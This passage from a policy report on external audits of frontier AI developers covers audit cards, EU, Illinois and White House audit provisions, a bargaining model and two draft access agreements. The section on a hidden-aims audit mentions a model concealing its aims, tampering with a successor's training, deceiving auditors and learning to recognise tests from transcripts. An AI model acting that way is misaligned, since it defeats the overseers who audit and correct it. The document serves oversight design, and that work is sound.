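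Even an accurate report goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to list the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when one of them changes. A finding about a filter might lapse when the developer retrains the filter. This protects the audience from a developer that keeps advertising an old result, but the developer has to pay for audits more often.

### Telling readers about the conditions

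Readers can't judge an audit without knowing its terms. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose a standard summary of them, either as a separate document or as part of the report. It covers six subjects:

- who the auditors are, including their expertise and background
- what they examined, and when the result will be out of date
- how they examined it
- what access, computing power, time and money they had
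- how they were selected and paid
- who reviewed the work, and how readers can get errors corrected

Throughout the card, the auditors also have to justify their choices and state their assumptions and the limits of their findings.

Staufer and colleagues scored how much 20 reports on frontier systems from 2023 to early 2025 disclosed, giving 0 for no information on a subject, 1 for a little and 2 for a full account. They did not judge the quality of the tests. The average score was 1.25 for what the auditors examined, 0.35 for access and resources, and 0.15 for how auditors were selected and paid. Thirteen reports gave no information about access, and 17 gave none about selection or payment. Some of the 20 were developers' reports on their own models, for which the choice of auditor may have seemed irrelevant. The public reports from the deep-access audits of 2026 often disclosed more.

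Audit cards take auditors little effort and favour those who negotiated good terms, because readers can see those terms. They also show when a developer allowed only a few days of black-box testing. Such a developer has a reason to resist them, so the access agreement should require a card before the results are in. A card doesn't make a weak audit stronger, and an auditor could fill it in with vague phrases such as "appropriate access".

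### What the law gives auditors

In the European Union, developers can voluntarily sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice and use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to the European Commission, the code's chapter on safety and security is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki describes an appendix that requires these companies to have independent external evaluators test their models. A developer is exempt if it demonstrates that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it cannot appoint a qualified evaluator. The second exemption could reward a developer for offering terms that no good auditor would accept, unless regulators check what it offered.

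Under the code, developers promise these evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. Charnock and colleagues match this standard to their Access Levels, which all allow at least 20 business days, far longer than many auditors had in 2025. But a developer could argue that black-box access is "appropriate" for a minor update, even if the auditor expected white-box access, and under those levels the developer might be right.

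Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers when its governor signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). From 2028, any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year must hire an auditor every year. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result.

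The auditor checks whether the developer has met the act's requirements, above all whether it has published a plan for managing catastrophic risks and followed it. The plan must cover ten subjects, including theft of the weights and risks from models used inside the company. But the developer sets its own thresholds for danger, so it can pass by following a weak plan. The audit is useful for showing its audience whether the developer follows its plan, but it doesn't show whether the plan is adequate.

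For this purpose the auditor has a right to "all materials reasonably necessary", including the unredacted versions of everything the act requires the developer to publish. This is outside-the-box access. The act doesn't mention weights, activations or interviews, so an auditor who wanted them would have to argue that they were necessary. The developer may require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises, and may restrict copying and note-taking. These limits reduce the risk of leaks, but they make it harder for the auditor to analyse thousands of pages or to show later what it saw.

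The auditor must report its methods, the kind of information it reviewed, any conflicts of interest and the people involved, so the report will contain much of what belongs on an audit card. The developer must publish the report within 30 days of receiving it, but may redact it to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with legal duties. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text.

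The developer redacts the report, and the act's section on audits gives the auditor no right to challenge the redactions or to publish independently. State officials can demand only a redacted copy. Another section exempts unredacted reports that the state holds from freedom of information requests, so legislators seem to have expected officials to obtain some. Even so, the auditor and the developer may be the only ones who read the whole report.

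Auditors gain a guaranteed market, and the auditing institute AVERI endorsed the bill, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Developers gain some protection against duplicate work, because the act allows Illinois to accept an equivalent federal audit instead.

California and New York already required large developers to report on safety, but neither required an annual audit when Levi and colleagues compared their laws with the Illinois act in July 2026. California's governor signed two laws on AI auditors that September.

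### The White House accord

The six companies that signed the White House accord in September 2026 promised four layers of control. According to the text quoted in the Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, each company will monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", and appoint an independent board committee to receive reports from the other three layers. The clause on auditors doesn't specify what access they get, what qualifies them or who may read their findings. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) calls the approach voluntary and light.

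The companies agreed in December to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026. By the same date they will announce how they plan to introduce technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies also "aim" to have the board committees meet by then, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that no date has been set for the auditors to finish.

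The order of these deadlines favours the developers, who will choose auditors, and perhaps agree on terms, a month before the standards are due. The auditors will assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the companies decide what the controls are intended to do. An auditor could still negotiate a good agreement by insisting on seeing the standards first, or on the right to comment on whether they are adequate.

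The accord has some value for auditors. A company that has publicly promised an audit would find it embarrassing not to hire an auditor, and the board committee lets auditors report to someone other than the managers they are auditing. The signatories also accept that it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

### Permission or a right

In the absence of uniform rules, auditors face what NPR calls a "lopsided power dynamic". A small constructed model shows where it comes from, and how a law could change it. Let b be what a developer gains from an audit, c what the terms cost it, and r what it loses by refusing to have an audit. The developer prefers an audit to no audit when

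b − c ≥ −r, or c ≤ b + r.

Suppose an audit gains the developer 4 units of value through customers' trust, but the auditor wants broad access and the freedom to publish, which would lose the developer 7. If the audit is voluntary and the developer can refuse without penalty, it will reject any terms that lose it more than 4, so the auditor has to give something up, often the right to publish. If a law imposes a penalty of 5 for refusing, the developer will accept terms that lose it up to 9, and the auditor can get everything it asked for.

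This assumes there is only one auditor. If a rival will accept terms that cost the developer 2, the developer can hire the rival and still obey the law. A duty to be audited therefore gives auditors power as a group but not individually, and the least demanding auditor may set the terms for all of them. If the law also sets minimum terms that cost the developer 6, the rival can no longer undercut a careful auditor by much, and the audience gets most of what the careful auditor wanted.

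The Illinois act sets minimum terms on access to documents and on the contents of the report, but it leaves publication largely to the developer. Auditors who want stronger terms will have to bargain for them, and a demanding auditor could lose the work to one who asks for less. Auditors could limit this competition by agreeing on common terms and refusing to work without them.

An auditor who works by permission has to worry that the developer won't invite it back after a harsh report. A legal right of access and a fixed appointment remove that worry, so the auditor may report more of what it finds. The developer loses some control, but a good report becomes more valuable to it because customers know it couldn't have sent the auditor away.

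### Two agreements

The best terms for an access agreement depend on the question the audit is meant to answer. The table contains draft terms for two hypothetical audits. One examines whether a new model hides its aims from its developer during training. The other examines whether a finished product that ranks job applicants treats men and women unequally.

| Term | Hidden aims during training | Unequal treatment of groups |
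|---|---|---|
| Question | Did any version we examined pursue aims that it concealed? | Does the product rank equally qualified men and women differently? |
| Auditor and payment | A team that knows how companies train such models, on a flat fee for two years | A specialist in statistics and discrimination, on a flat fee for each audit |
| Access | Versions saved during training, with fine-tuning, activations and unedited reasoning; training data; records of the developer's corrections | The product with its normal filters and instructions, and records of past decisions |
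| Proof of the right model | A fingerprint of each saved version, including the final one | A share of the queries sent through ordinary customer accounts |
| Data, computing power and time | 3,000 random transcripts from each stage of training; computing power for fine-tuning; from the start of training until six weeks after it ends | 10,000 applications for each group; little computing power; 20 business days |
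| Staff | Private talks with anyone who works on the training run | One engineer who can explain the records |
| Method | Auditor decides, subject to a veto on security grounds; no audit transcripts in later training data | Auditor decides and keeps the test applications private |
| First to see findings | The safety team and the board committee, within a day if the model is already in use | The developer, ten days before publication, to correct errors |
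| Publication | 30 days after the audit; up to 90 for details that could help someone evade the safeguards; auditor may disclose redactions and their effect | In full, except for personal data |
| Disputes | An outside expert reads the unredacted evidence and decides within two weeks | A second auditor repeats the test |
| Follow-up | Old and new tests on the repaired model and the next training run | New applications after each repair or major update |

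The agreements differ most over access because the evidence is in different places. Unequal treatment appears in the product's decisions, so the auditor needs many of them and hardly anything else. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap Δ between two groups, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, it needs roughly

n = 2p(1 − p) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / Δ²

applications from each group, where p is the share of applicants the product ranks favourably. If p is one half and the auditor wants to detect a gap of 2 percentage points, n is 9,800. With only 1,000 applications per group, it could reliably detect only gaps of about 6 points.

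A hidden aim may not appear in the finished model's answers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version come too late, because some of the worst risks arise while the developer is using the model internally. A model with hidden aims might, for example, tamper with the training of its successor. The first agreement therefore starts with the training run and requires a warning within a day. Apollo Research also says the danger depends as much on the company's monitoring and procedures as on the model, and an auditor can hardly assess those without talking to staff.

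The agreements also protect against different kinds of deception. A developer may suspect that its product discriminates and prefer not to have this confirmed, since the finding could lead to lawsuits, so the auditor sends some queries through accounts that the developer can't recognise. In the other audit, the developer may know no more than the auditor about what the model is hiding, and should want to find out. The model is more likely than the developer to deceive the auditor, so the agreement keeps audit transcripts out of training, because they could teach a later model what the tests look like. The developer's interests are more likely to diverge from the public's after the audit, if a bad finding would delay a release.

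The fairness audit is easier to publish because a report of unequal treatment gives attackers nothing to use. Disputes are also easier to settle, because if a developer rejects the finding, someone else can send another 20,000 applications and count the results. That method can't settle a dispute about a model's aims, so the agreement needs an expert who can look at the same evidence as the auditor.

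The fairness auditor can reach a firmer conclusion. If it finds no gap in 9,800 applications per group, it can report that the true gap for applicants like these is probably below 1.4 percentage points. The auditor looking for hidden aims can report only that it found no sign of them in the versions and transcripts it examined.

If negotiations fail, the fairness auditor can still buy access as a customer and do a weaker audit, as long as the terms of use allow it. The developer knows this, which strengthens the auditor's position. An auditor who wants to examine a training run has no such alternative, so a legal right of access would help that auditor most.
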